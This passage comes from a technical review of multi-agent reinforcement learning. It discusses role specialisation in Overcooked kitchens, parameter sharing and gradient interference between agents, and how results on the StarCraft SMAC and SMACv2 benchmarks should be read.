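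| Below 0.1 | 22.3% | Generalist | Fully generalist |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 2.8% | Generalist | Mixed |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 26.0% | Specialist | Mixed |
| Above 0.9 | 48.9% | Specialist | Fully specialised |

About a third of the "specialist" runs are therefore also "mixed". Cooks with a high score don't necessarily cooperate, either, because waiting isn't one of the seven actions that JSD counts. Suppose one cook makes every one-onion soup alone, while the other picks up a bowl once and then stands still. The first cook performs five kinds of action equally often and the second performs only one, so the pair scores 0.61 and counts as specialists.

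*Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) describes two language-model agents that earned a high reward in an Overcooked kitchen where each could reach everything. One agent used 69% of its choices to load onions and also did all the later steps, while the other waited 72% of the time.

Mieczkowski and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression that predicted from $S$ alone whether a pair would score 0.5 or more. It was right 74.2% of the time, but about 75% of the runs were above the threshold, so always predicting "specialist" would have done as well. Its predictions of generalists were right only 46% of the time.

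Larger kitchens tended to produce more specialisation regardless of their bottlenecks, so the second experiment fixed the grid at 5 × 5. It used six floor plans with one or two pots, four arrangements of workstations, three recipes and ten seeds. Of the 140 usable combinations, 81 produced specialists and 59 generalists. The correlation strengthened to −0.67, and the regression's accuracy rose to 90.9%.

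This is much better evidence, but it rests on few cases. The researchers averaged over the four arrangements, which leaves 36 data points. The published accuracy and precision are consistent with one mistake on a test set of 11. The number of pots again had a large effect, with an average JSD of 0.68 for one pot and 0.28 for two. The effect of space came mostly from a single floor plan with a long divider, which averaged 0.75, while the other five averaged between 0.30 and 0.40.

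The two experiments show where specialisation emerges. They don't establish that specialists performed better there, because neither compared a team of generalists with a team of specialists in the same kitchen.

### Roles that the task didn't need

The third experiment gives a reason to doubt that step. Mieczkowski and colleagues tested a kitchen at seven sizes, adding empty space that didn't change the best strategy. In one condition the cooks could walk into the added space, and in the other they could only observe it. For three-onion soup, the best strategy was for both cooks to work as generalists.

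| Three-onion soup | Average JSD | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest kitchen | 0.31 | 13.7 |
| Largest kitchen, cooks can enter the extra space | 0.75 | 6.7 |
| Largest kitchen, cooks can't enter it | 0.71 | 6.5 |

The best strategy was the same throughout, so the figure of 13.7 means that pairs in the largest kitchens earned less than half of what was possible. These pairs were more specialised but performed worse, so finding roles in a trained team does not prove that the task required them.

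The link between JSD and kitchen size is less regular than the paper's main text suggests. When the cooks could enter the extra space, JSD rose with kitchen size (a correlation of 0.75 over seven sizes). When they couldn't, every enlarged kitchen still had a higher average JSD than the smallest, but there was no steady trend (a correlation of −0.04). With one-onion soup, reward hardly depended on size in either condition. In the larger kitchens, some three-onion runs failed so badly that the cooks did nothing useful, and the JSD averages leave those runs out.

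Mieczkowski and colleagues think that specialisation is a local optimum that is easier to find when exploration is difficult. A cook that only carries onions has fewer routes to learn than one that makes whole soups. In a conference abstract on the same work, *A Normative Account of Specialization*, Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025) suggest more favourably that specialisation may make learning easier. Both can be true, but the three-onion pairs lost about half their reward by specialising.

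### Whether the cooks shared a policy

It is unclear whether the two cooks shared weights. The training appendix describes "two independent agents" that learned "through self-play". Self-play usually means that one policy controls every player, while "independent" suggests a separate network for each cook. If the cooks shared weights, the experiments contain many examples of one network dividing a job between its copies; otherwise, they show only how separate policies behave.

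In principle, sharing a policy need not reduce performance in these kitchens, even where roles are useful. Each cook observes the whole kitchen, and two cooks can't stand on the same square, so they never have the same local state. This satisfies the extra condition in Chen and colleagues' theorem, provided each cook's observation shows which of the two it is. A shared policy could then follow a rule such as "the cook nearer the onions fetches them". The appendix mentions only that the observation shows which squares contain an agent. If the observation didn't distinguish the cook from its partner, both copies of the policy would receive identical input and face the same problem as in the XOR game.

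### Costs that the formula leaves out

Mieczkowski and colleagues note that their model doesn't cover agents that switch roles partway through a task, or tasks where generalist and specialist teams do equally well. They also note that it assumes all agents have the same abilities and ignores coordination overhead, which probably grows with team size.

They add that the formula extends to larger teams if the shares $f(i)$ are recalculated each time an agent joins. In the one-pot kitchen, the original shares give a speed-up of 1.25 for a third cook. But the first two cooks have already shortened the walking, so cooking takes up 57% of the time instead of 40%, and the recalculated speed-up is 1.17.

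Coordination overhead can cancel the whole benefit of using a team. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of one to five copies of the same language model on sets of 20 coding subtasks. The share of the work that could be done in parallel was 90%, 50% or 20%, which under Amdahl's law limits the speed-up from five agents to 3.6, 1.7 or 1.2 times.

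When the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, the speed-ups followed this order but generally stayed below the caps. The median speed-up across all teams and tasks was 1.36. When the agents chose their own subtasks, the median fell to 0.88, so the typical team took longer than one agent working alone. The formula does not account for the difficulty of dividing up subtasks, which even generalists face.

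Strict roles can also make a team less productive. In *Too Many Specialists*, Panny, Mehrotra and colleagues (2026) simulated a kitchen staffed by agents that follow fixed rules and don't learn. When every agent refused work outside its own skill, the team finished significantly fewer meals because agents stood idle when they could have helped with other tasks. The loss was smaller when the specialists also actively looked for tasks that suited them.

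The formula's assumption that agents can switch between steps without losing time matters most when the steps are far apart. In *The Evaluation Cost of Task Specialization in Evolutionary Multi-Robot Systems*, Leopardi, Hamann and colleagues (2026) simulated robots that push objects from a source area down a 3-metre slope into a cache, and from there to a target. The task looks highly parallel because every robot can do the whole job alone, but robots climb the slope at a fifth of their normal speed, which takes at least 15 seconds of a 60-second trial. Specialists avoid the climb because "droppers" stay at the top and "collectors" at the bottom.

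Leopardi and colleagues evolved the robots' neural networks, with one set of weights for all the generalists in a team. Specialist teams had two sets, and each set received half of the training budget. The generalists matched or beat the specialists until the budget reached a certain size, which was smaller for larger teams:

| Robots in the team | Generalists keep up to a budget of |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 generations |
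| 4 | 300 generations |
| 6 | 100 generations |
| 8 | 30 generations |

The generalists kept up at first because they needed less training, but beyond these training budgets the specialists did better, clearly with eight robots and less reliably with two.

In an earlier experiment with two simulated robots, Leopardi, Hamann and colleagues (2026, *On the Cost of Evolving Task Specialization in Multi-Robot Systems*) also found that pairs of identical generalists beat dropper–collector pairs. They attribute this mainly to the specialists' dependence on each other, since the team does badly if either one does, and two robots have to find and grasp each object instead of one. However, the comparison favoured the generalists, because training a generalist took about ten days of computing and training a specialist took two. There were also only three runs of each.

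*Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks* (2026) reports a similar trade-off among simulated problem solvers, where generalists do better than specialists when the agents' computational limits are tight but worse when they are loose.

This seems to contradict the third Overcooked experiment, in which difficult learning led to more specialisation. The difference is probably that the cooks trained together for the same number of steps whatever they ended up doing, so specialising took no extra training, whereas Leopardi's specialists had to learn two jobs in separate training runs.

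Generalist training doesn't always produce generalists. In three of the five runs with eight-robot teams, the robots divided the work by themselves, although they had the same weights, no memory and no ID. Robots that started near the source became droppers, those that started near the cache or the target became collectors, and none crossed the slope.

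## What sharing does to learning

A shared policy benefits from the team's whole training budget, which separate policies would have to split. But each agent's updates also change the weights its teammates use, a problem that separate policies don't have.

### Learning from everyone's experience

If each of $n$ agents records one sample per time step, a shared policy gets $n$ training samples per step, while each separate policy gets one. *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications* (2025) describes sharing as multiplying the training batch by the number of matching agents.

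The real gain is usually smaller, because agents in the same episode have related experiences and often receive the same reward. Suppose each agent's estimate of the gradient has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two estimates have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2\left(1 + (n-1)\rho\right)}{n}$$

If their samples are uncorrelated, 16 agents give as much information as 16 independent samples. With a correlation of $\rho = 0.1$ they are worth about 6.4 samples, and with $\rho = 0.5$ fewer than two. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Swarm Systems* (2018) ran ten parallel workers for 2,048 time steps each but kept the samples of only eight randomly chosen agents per worker, which still gave 163,840 samples per update.

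Pooling experience helps most when rewards are rare. Suppose each robot has a 1% chance per episode of finding a reward that only it receives. With separate policies, a robot needs about 100 episodes on average to get its first useful example, whatever its teammates find. With 16 robots and a shared policy, the chance that at least one finds the reward is $1 - 0.99^{16} \approx 15\%$ per episode, and all 16 learn from it.

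Christianos and colleagues tested a warehouse task of this kind. Each robot sees only the 3 × 3 square around itself and receives a reward of 1 for delivering a requested shelf of its own colour. With four robots, separate policies and an ID-conditioned shared policy did about equally well, with total returns of 2.9 and 2.4. With 16 robots, the total return was 0.3 for separate policies and 21.3 for the ID-conditioned policy, although the latter varied widely between runs (standard deviation 15.1). A shared policy without an ID reached only 1.0. The robots came in two colours with different sets of actions, so pooling helped little when the network couldn't distinguish between them.

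*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer et al., 2020) reports a similar pattern across nine algorithms and 25 tasks. Its shared networks also received agent IDs. Sharing raised the average return in every group of tasks except the matrix games, and the gains were largest where rewards were sparse. These average gains don't seem to be statistically significant, though the gains for some combinations of algorithm and task do.

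Sharing also saves computing time. With 30 agents, Christianos and colleagues found that training one network per group of similar agents took roughly half as long as training 30 separate networks. With 200 agents, they couldn't train separate networks.

Pooling spreads the effects of bad actions as well as good ones. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 900 agents on a grid play the Prisoner's Dilemma with their four neighbours, and all learn through one network. Each agent observes only its own last action and its neighbours'. When the agents explored more, cooperation collapsed, and the network's values for cooperating and defecting moved closer together. Splitting the population into ten groups, each with its own network, reduced the problem. The groups were random, so grouping similar agents can't explain the improvement. But these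 agents maximise their own payoffs, so a team with a common reward may respond differently.

### Changing the size of the team

A shared policy can run on more agents than it trained with if its input size doesn't depend on team size. This is another advantage over separate policies, which leave a new agent without a network. One-hot agent IDs remove this advantage, because a network trained with four agents has no input for a fifth agent's ID.

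In *Capability-Aware Shared Hypernetworks for Flexible Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Coordination* (2025), researchers trained policies on teams of four robots and ran them, without further training, on teams of twelve with twice as much material to transport or prey to catch. Each robot observed only its three nearest neighbours, so its input stayed the same size. The researchers' network, CASH, which adjusts to each robot's abilities, completed 67% of the transport task, against 45% and 32% for two simpler networks. In the hunting task, the three networks caught 68%, 67% and 58% of the prey. The standard deviations were between 20 and 40 percentage points, so only the transport result suggests a difference. The researchers think hunting became easier because predators need less coordination when they and their prey are more crowded.

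A policy that learned alongside different teammates can also work when every agent runs a copy of it. In *Post-Training Policy Replication for Strategy-Following Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning across Team Sizes* (2026), the researchers trained a team of four agents, then copied one of the four resulting policies to every agent in teams of three, four and five. In teams of four, the copies earned 7.1% less reward and collected 6.7% fewer objects than agents that had kept their own policies. The agents with their own policies had also trained for longer, 50,000 episodes rather than 30,000, so copying may not account for the whole gap. The researchers assigned regions to the agents, so the copies did not have to work out which agent should go where.

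*Mean-Field Sampling for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a theoretical reason why a small team can stand in for a large one. In its model, $n$ interchangeable agents interact with one central agent, and only the overall distribution of their states and actions matters. If training uses $k$ of the $n$ agents, the error in the learned values is at most a constant times

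$$\sqrt{\frac{n-k+1}{8kn}}$$

With $k = 10$, the error is 0.107 for a team of 100 and 0.112 for a team of 10,000, so the size of the full team hardly matters. Raising $k$ to 40 in the larger team halves the error to 0.056. The result doesn't help with tasks like the permutation game, where one agent's choice can ruin the outcome and Diamond Attention failed when a third agent was added.

### How two agents' updates cancel

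In the earlier toy case, two agents with identical histories had to go different ways, and their gradients cancelled. Now suppose the agents are robots whose shared policy also receives each robot's ID. Robot 1 should go left and robot 2 right. Both observe the same single input, equal to 1, and robot $i$'s log-odds of going left are $w + u_i$, where $w$ is the weight on the observation and $u_i$ is the weight on robot $i$'s ID. All the weights start at zero, so each robot goes left with probability ½.

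On one attempt, robot 1 goes left, robot 2 goes right and the team earns 1. The robots' gradients for $(w, u_1, u_2)$ are

$$g_1 = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2}, 0\right), \qquad g_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, 0, -\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Robot 1's experience pushes $w$ up and robot 2's pushes it down by the same amount. The sum is $(0, ½, -½)$, so only the ID weights change. This is gradient interference, in which updates that help one agent's behaviour harm another's because both change the same weights. Researchers measure it with the cosine similarity between the agents' gradients:

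$$\cos(g_1, g_2) = \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_1 \rVert \, \lVert g_2 \rVert} = \frac{-1/4}{1/2} = -\tfrac{1}{2}$$

A similarity of 1 means that the gradients point the same way, 0 that they are perpendicular, and −1 that they are exactly opposed. If both robots had needed to go left, the similarity would have been +½ and $w$ would have moved twice as far as from one robot's experience alone. Summing the gradients therefore produces both the gain from pooling and the harm from interference.

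The conflict grows with the size of the observation. If both robots observe $m$ inputs equal to 1 instead of a single such input, the similarity between their gradients becomes $-m/(m+1)$, which is −0.91 for $m = 10$. If the policy receives only the ID, $m$ is zero and the gradients don't conflict.

In this one-layer policy the conflict does little harm, because the ID weights still learn to separate the robots. In a deeper network, the ID shifts the activity of the first hidden layer by an amount specific to each agent, but all the later weights process a mixture of ID and observation, and every agent's updates change them.

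*GradPS* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) identifies "futile neurons" in shared networks, where updates from different agents largely cancel out, and links them to slow learning and a lack of diversity. *HPS* splits each update to a neuron's weights into a change of direction, which alters the pattern of inputs the neuron responds to, and a change of scale, which alters how strongly it responds. Agents mostly agreed on direction and disagreed on scale, so the conflict may be narrower than *GradPS* suggests, and much of what agents learn may still be worth sharing.

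### Two games with opposite demands

Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *HyperMARL*, built two games to compare the three arrangements. In both, an episode lasts ten rounds, and in each round $n$ agents each choose one of $n$ actions after observing every agent's action from the previous round.

- In the Specialisation game, an agent earns 1 if nobody else chose its action, and $1/k$ if $k$ agents chose it.
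- In the Synchronisation game, an agent earns $1/(n-k+1)$ if $k$ agents, including itself, chose its action, so everyone earns 1 when all choose the same action.

In Specialisation, the $k$ agents that choose the same action share a total reward of 1, so the average reward per agent is the number of different actions chosen, divided by $n$.

The table gives the average reward over ten training runs, after 10,000 steps with the basic policy-gradient algorithm REINFORCE. The last column is what agents would earn by choosing at random, calculated from the rewards.

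| Game and number of agents | Separate policies | ID-conditioned shared policy | Shared policy | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialisation, 2 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Specialisation, 4 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| Specialisation, 8 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.66 |
| Specialisation, 16 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| Synchronisation, 2 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Synchronisation, 4 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
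| Synchronisation, 8 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Synchronisation, 16 | 0.07 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.07 |

The shared policy's Specialisation scores are $1/n$, which means all the agents chose the same action. Observing past actions didn't help because no agent can tell which past action is its own, as in the repeated XOR game with an unlabelled list. If the policy settles on one action for each list, all $n$ agents choose it and each earns $1/n$.

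A shared policy can choose its actions at random. Tessera and colleagues prove that with two agents a shared policy earns at most 0.75, by choosing each action half the time. With $n$ agents, choosing uniformly at random earns $1 - (1 - 1/n)^n$, which is 0.64 for 16 agents, about ten times what the shared policy scored. Either training drove the policy towards a single action or the evaluation used each agent's most probable action, and the scores are consistent with both.

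The random-choice column shows that, with 16 agents, separate policies scored no better than random choice in either game. In the Synchronisation game, they were already at that level with four agents. Tessera and colleagues' conclusion that separate policies excel at specialisation is well supported only for teams of two. In larger teams, separate policies got a high Specialisation score mainly because agents that differ at random already cover many actions.

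The ID-conditioned policy scored poorly in both games. In the Specialisation game, its score of 0.13 means the 16 agents together chose only about two different actions. In the Synchronisation game, it scored 0.55, perhaps because the IDs made the agents differ when they should have acted alike.

### Removing everything but the ID

Tessera and colleagues then removed the observation from the ID-conditioned policy, leaving only the agent's ID as input. The policy's Specialisation score improved for every team size they tested. The agents' gradients were nearly perpendicular, whereas their cosine similarity had been negative with the observation included.

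This may be because the agents' inputs are so similar. The published weight counts imply that, with 16 agents, the network has 256 observation inputs, one for each combination of agent and action, and 16 ID inputs. At any moment, 16 observation inputs and one ID input equal 1. Two agents therefore share 16 active inputs and differ only in which ID input is active, so the cosine similarity between their inputs is 16/17, or about 0.94. At the start of training, the network will tend to treat them almost identically. The list of actions also changes from round to round, so the network has to learn to respond to the ID while the other inputs keep changing.

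Removing the observation also shrinks the network, from 18,512 weights to 2,128 for 16 agents, which could have made learning easier by itself. But the improvement also appeared with two agents, where the network shrank only from 74 weights to 42. In a one-shot version of the games, where agents have no past actions to observe, the ID-conditioned policy stayed close to the best possible score in the Specialisation game and reached it in the Synchronisation game, with up to 32 agents. So the ID causes trouble only when the network receives it alongside an observation.

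Most tasks require agents to react to what they see, so discarding the observation is not a general solution, even though an agent needs only its ID to play the Specialisation game perfectly. The usual way to provide both is still to append the ID to the other inputs. *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* (2026) does this with the ID written as a binary number. A binary code is compact, but some IDs share active inputs. For example, agents 5 (101) and 7 (111) share two, so their updates can conflict even in the weights that process the ID.

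### Agents that cannot see their own colour

Christianos and colleagues studied interference in Blind-particle Spread, their task in which each agent must find the landmark that matches its own colour, which it cannot see. Separate policies learn the task easily because each has only one landmark to reach and frequent rewards guide it there. A shared policy without an ID learns to steer every agent to a compromise position. A shared policy that receives the ID has all the information it needs, but must learn which IDs go with which colour.

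In one experiment, the researchers kept ten agents and raised the number of colours from one to eight. The ID-conditioned policy's return fell sharply with only three colours. To find out whether the network was too small, they widened it as the colours increased, from 128 units per layer to 401. This gave it about 18,000 weights per colour, as many as the original network had in total, but it still didn't learn the tasks. They concluded that agents interfere with each other's learning, but they inferred this by ruling out network size and did not measure the gradients.

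This experiment used a harder version of the task, in which agents of different colours also have different kinds of observation. The network therefore had to handle inputs whose meaning depended on the agent, as well as several destinations. Other results from the same paper help to separate these two difficulties. The table shows the agents' total return, where closer to zero is better.

| Agents and colours | Observations | Separate policies | ID-conditioned shared policy | Shared policy |
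|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 agents, 3 colours | Same kind | −190 | −221 | −612 |
| 15 agents, 3 colours | Different kinds | −188 | −293 | −571 |
| 30 agents, 5 colours | Same kind | −401 | −547 | −1,438 |
| 30 agents, 5 colours | Different kinds | −398 | −948 | −1,423 |

With three colours and the same kind of observation, the ID-conditioned policy did only slightly worse than separate policies. Most of the sharp fall at three colours therefore seems to come from the different observations. With five colours, the ID-conditioned policy did clearly worse in both versions.

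Tessera and colleagues reran the version with the same kind of observation, using the original code, and found a similar pattern. With three colours and 15 agents, the ID-conditioned policy scored −228 and separate policies scored −217, a difference well within the uncertainty. With five colours and 30 agents, the ID-conditioned policy scored −835 and separate policies scored −403.

It is unclear whether uneven group sizes worsen interference. They might, because a large group contributes more than a small one to the summed shared update. When Christianos and colleagues split 30 agents into groups of 15, 9, 2, 2 and 2, the ID-conditioned policy scored worse than with five equal groups (−722 against −547). In the rerun, it scored slightly better with uneven groups (−781 against −835).

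### What a network can represent and what training finds

By Terry and colleagues' theorem, a policy that receives an ID can represent any set of separate policies. The small networks in Tessera's games don't need the theorem, because we can write down a perfect solution by hand. For the Specialisation game, set every observation weight to zero and let each ID activate one hidden unit, which strongly favours one action. Agent 1 then always chooses action 1, agent 2 action 2, and so on. For the Synchronisation game, ignore all the inputs and always favour action 1. Training found neither solution with 16 agents:

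| 16 agents | Specialisation, best possible | Specialisation, measured | Synchronisation, best possible | Synchronisation, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate policies | 1 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.07 |
| ID-conditioned shared policy | 1 | 0.13 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Shared policy | 0.64 | 0.06 | 1 | 1.00 |

The network's limits explain only part of the gap between the shared policy's score and a perfect one in the Specialisation game. All the other gaps between measured and perfect scores come from learning. The shared policy scores perfectly in the Synchronisation game because its agents always have the same action probabilities, so once training settles on any action, they all choose it.

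More training doesn't necessarily close such gaps. In Dispersion, four agents have to collect four different pieces of food. Separate policies learned the best solution within 20 million steps, but when Tessera and colleagues trained an ID-conditioned policy for 40 million, it still settled on a poor one. Enlarging the ID-conditioned network didn't close the gap either, just as it hadn't in Blind-particle Spread.

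ID-conditioned policies learned different behaviours in Navigation, where agents travel to assigned goals. With two or four agents and different goals, they performed about as well as separate policies. Tessera and colleagues suggest that this is because Navigation continually rewards agents for getting closer to their goals, whereas Dispersion's rewards are sparse. But Blind-particle Spread also gives frequent rewards, and ID-conditioned policies did badly there with five colours, so frequent rewards alone don't prevent interference.

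## What the standard benchmarks show

Tessera's and Christianos's groups designed their tasks to expose the weaknesses of sharing. Most researchers instead judge a method on a few public benchmarks, and for years the most popular was the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, or SMAC. SMAC is a set of small battles in the video game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit, sees only what is within a fixed distance, and fights alongside its teammates against units controlled by the game's built-in AI. Most map names list the units. On 3s5z, each side has three stalkers and five zealots, and on 5m_vs_6m, five marines face six.

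### Ten StarCraft maps

Much of the case for parameter sharing on SMAC comes from *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games*, which presents MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO. Every agent runs the same policy network on its own observation. On SMAC that observation includes the agent's ID, so the shared policy is ID-conditioned. During training, a critic with access to the whole battle estimates values.

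Let $r$ be the probability of an action under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that chose it, and let $A$ be the action's advantage. With $B$ time steps and $n$ agents, training maximises

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{Bn} \sum_{i=1}^{B} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \min\left( r_i^{(k)} A_i^{(k)},\ \mathrm{clip}\big(r_i^{(k)}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon\big) A_i^{(k)} \right)$$

plus a small bonus for randomness. The clip function limits $r$ to the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$, which removes the incentive to move the policy far in one update. The double sum pools all the agents' samples into one update.

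In 2022, Fu and colleagues compared the three arrangements on ten SMAC maps, along with RODE, a 2020 role-based method by Wang, Gupta and colleagues. RODE groups the available actions by their effects, and each agent regularly picks a group and chooses its actions from it. An agent can switch groups during a battle, so these roles are less permanent than those usually studied in this area.

The table gives the median percentage of battles won, over six training runs for the first three methods. The last column, from the PPO experiments, gives the ID-conditioned policy's score after only as much training as RODE had.

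| Map | Agents | ID-conditioned | Shared | Separate | RODE | ID-conditioned, RODE's training length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 5 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 96.9 |
| 1c3s5z | 9 | 100.0 | 97.4 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 3 | 100.0 | 96.7 | 93.8 | 78.9 | 98.4 |
| 3s5z | 8 | 96.9 | 95.2 | 80.4 | 93.8 | 71.9 |
| corridor | 6 | 100.0 | 92.6 | 82.2 | 65.6 | 93.8 |
| MMM2 | 10 | 90.6 | 92.3 | 13.0 | 89.8 | 51.6 |
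| 10m_vs_11m | 10 | 96.9 | 86.5 | 78.4 | 95.3 | 81.2 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 6 | 88.3 | 79.9 | 11.4 | 78.1 | 78.1 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 8 | 84.4 | 42.3 | 37.8 | 96.8 | 75.0 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 5 | 89.1 | 35.3 | 44.4 | 71.1 | 65.6 |

The shared policy without IDs won more than 92% of battles on six of the ten maps. One of them is MMM2, where separate policies won only 13.0%. The team on MMM2 includes a medivac, a unit that heals its teammates and cannot attack. A unit's observation includes its type, so one network can learn to heal when it controls the medivac and to shoot when it controls a marine.

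Agent IDs greatly improved the win rate on two maps. The ID-conditioned policy won 89.1% of games on 5m_vs_6m, against 35.3% without IDs, and 84.4% on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, against 42.3%, although its results on the second map varied widely between runs (standard deviation 34.0). Teams of identical units don't always need IDs, since the ten marines on 10m_vs_11m and the six hydralisks on 6h_vs_8z did fairly well without them. The ability to specialise can't fully explain the result on 5m_vs_6m, because separate policies also have that ability and won only 44.4%. The ID-conditioned policy may have done best because it combined individual behaviour with pooled experience.

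An ID can also help for reasons unrelated to roles. Fu's group gave the ID to the critic as well as the policy. The PPO researchers had found that on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, a team learned better if the critic's input for a dead unit still contained that unit's ID. Some of the ID's advantage on this map may therefore come from more accurate value estimates during training.

The ID-conditioned and separate columns in the 2022 table almost certainly come from the same runs as an appendix of *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games*, so they don't confirm the earlier PPO results. The figures match to the decimal, including the standard deviations, and the two papers have authors in common. Only the column for the shared policy without IDs is new.

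The comparison with RODE depends on how long the agents train. When the ID-conditioned policy gets its full training, it matches or beats RODE on nine of the ten maps. With equal training, RODE is ahead on six, including MMM2 (89.8% against 51.6%), and behind on two. RODE's roles may have sped up learning without improving the final team. But RODE also learns action values and reuses old experience, and PPO does neither, so its faster learning may not come from the roles.

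### Why separate policies lagged

Fu and colleagues suggest that separate policies keep up on maps with few agents and fall behind on maps with many, because the total number of weights grows with the number of agents. Their results don't fit this explanation very well. The gap between separate and ID-conditioned policies is 45 points on 5m_vs_6m, which has five agents, but less than one point on 1c3s5z, which has nine.

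The size of the gap fits better with how hard each map is to learn. On the three maps where the ID-conditioned policy already won more than 96% of battles after RODE's shorter training, the final gap is at most 6.2 points. On the other seven, it is at least 16.5 points. Separate policies had less data per network, so on MMM2 each one learned from a tenth of the samples that the shared network received. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* reports that MAPPO performs poorly when the batch falls below a critical size.

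If the lag comes from learning, it should change with the learning algorithm. In *FP3O*, Feng, Xing and colleagues (2023) trained four algorithms on six SMAC maps, with the same settings for every arrangement. On four of the maps, one shared network and separate networks finished within 10 percentage points of each other under every algorithm. The table shows the other two maps, again as median percentages of battles won.

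| Algorithm | 5m_vs_6m, one network | 5m_vs_6m, separate | 6h_vs_8z, one network | 6h_vs_8z, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 81.3 | 62.5 | 87.5 | 43.8 |
| IPPO | 62.5 | 62.5 | 87.5 | 46.9 |
| HAPPO | 18.8 | 68.8 | 53.1 | 43.8 |
| FP3O | 93.8 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 87.5 |

IPPO is PPO with a critic that sees only one agent's observation. HAPPO updates the agents one after another, assuming that changing one agent leaves the others unchanged. Shared weights break that assumption, which probably explains why HAPPO did so badly with a shared network on 5m_vs_6m. FP3O, the algorithm Feng and colleagues propose, updates all the agents in parallel, first independently, then again to account for the others' changes. They prove that the idealised version of this procedure never makes the team worse, whether or not the agents share weights.

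With FP3O, separate policies won 87.5% on 6h_vs_8z, where the PPO researchers' separate policies had won 11.4%. Even with MAPPO, Feng's group got 43.8%. A low score for separate policies on SMAC is therefore weak evidence about the map itself. (The main text of *FP3O* doesn't specify whether the single network received agent IDs, but MAPPO's 81.3% on 5m_vs_6m is much closer to Fu's result with IDs than to the 35.3% without them.)

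### Battles that agents can play from a script

Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, found a more basic problem with SMAC. They trained "open-loop" policies, which received only the time step and the agent's ID. Such a policy cannot see the enemy, its teammates or its own health, so it can only learn a script, such as "agent 3 moves left for five steps and then attacks enemy 2".

If a battle always starts the same way and the same actions always have the same results, a deterministic team fights an identical battle every time. Agents can then win by following a script that lists what each of them did at each step of an earlier victory.

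Scripts often work on SMAC. With MAPPO, they did as well as policies with full observations on 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z and bane_vs_bane. With QMIX, the value-learning method that failed on Bridge, they also did well on MMM2. Ellis and colleagues found only four maps on which neither algorithm could learn a good script: 5m_vs_6m, 6h_vs_8z, corridor and 3s5z_vs_3s6z.

They also took trained QMIX teams, hid every feature of the battle and found that the time step alone was almost enough to predict the team's estimated value. The error was between 5% and 10% of the average value for most of a battle and peaked at about 15%.

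Fu's table includes all four maps where scripts fail. The shared policy without IDs won over 92% of games on six maps, but agents can play five of those reasonably well without using their observations. The exception is corridor, where six zealots have to block a narrow passage against 24 zerglings. The shared policy won 92.6% there, against 82.2% for separate policies and 65.6% for RODE, which is the table's best evidence that a shared policy without IDs can coordinate in response to what happens. Scripts also fail on the two maps where the ID helped most, so on those maps the ID did more than tell each agent which fixed list of actions to follow.

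Open-loop results show that agents on many maps need not react to the battle. They don't show whether the agents need to behave differently from one another, because an ID lets agent 3 follow a different script from agent 4. One could test this by giving the policy only the time step, so that all the agents would have the same action probabilities at every step. Ellis and colleagues don't report such a test. A high score for a role-based method on SMAC doesn't show that agents need different roles either, because a team of generalists might do as well.

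### Random battles and foraging

SMACv2, which Ellis and colleagues built in response, draws unit types and starting positions at random before every battle. In some battles the two sides start as mirror images, and in others the agents start in the centre with enemies along the diagonals. Units also have more realistic sight and attack ranges. Open-loop policies did not perform well on any SMACv2 map.

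The random teams also make an agent's ID less informative. In SMAC, agent 1 has the same unit type and starting area in every battle, so its ID indicates both. In SMACv2, agent 1 may be a marine in one battle and a medivac in the next. A separate policy for agent 1 therefore can't specialise in healing and must learn to play every unit type from one agent's experience.

Sharing should therefore do well on SMACv2, and Kim, Oh and Kim (2026) found in *Prism* that it does. They trained teams of five with QMIX for 5 million steps, running each arrangement five times, and a shared policy without IDs outperformed separate policies. On one of the maps, the separate policies had about 197,000 weights in total, or roughly 39,000 each, so the shared policy did better with a much smaller network.

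Kim and colleagues got the same result with three agents and three pieces of food in Level-Based Foraging, a grid game in which agents can collect a piece of food only if those next to it have a high enough combined level. They think this is because the best strategy in both benchmarks is largely the same for every agent, such as heading for nearby food or attacking the nearest enemy.

This explanation is incomplete, because a good foraging team sometimes has to send an agent past the nearest item to help a teammate. But it is consistent with the heterogeneity gain that Amir's group found for foraging, because their identical agents had to make the same choice, not just follow the same rule.

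Sharing also helped with 16 robots in the warehouse task described earlier, but there the gain was large only when the network received agent IDs.

### Football

Google Research Football is a simulated football game. Its "academy" scenarios are short drills in which a few agents try to score against opponents that a fixed program controls. Fu and colleagues compared ID-conditioned and separate policies on six drills, but did not include a shared policy without IDs.

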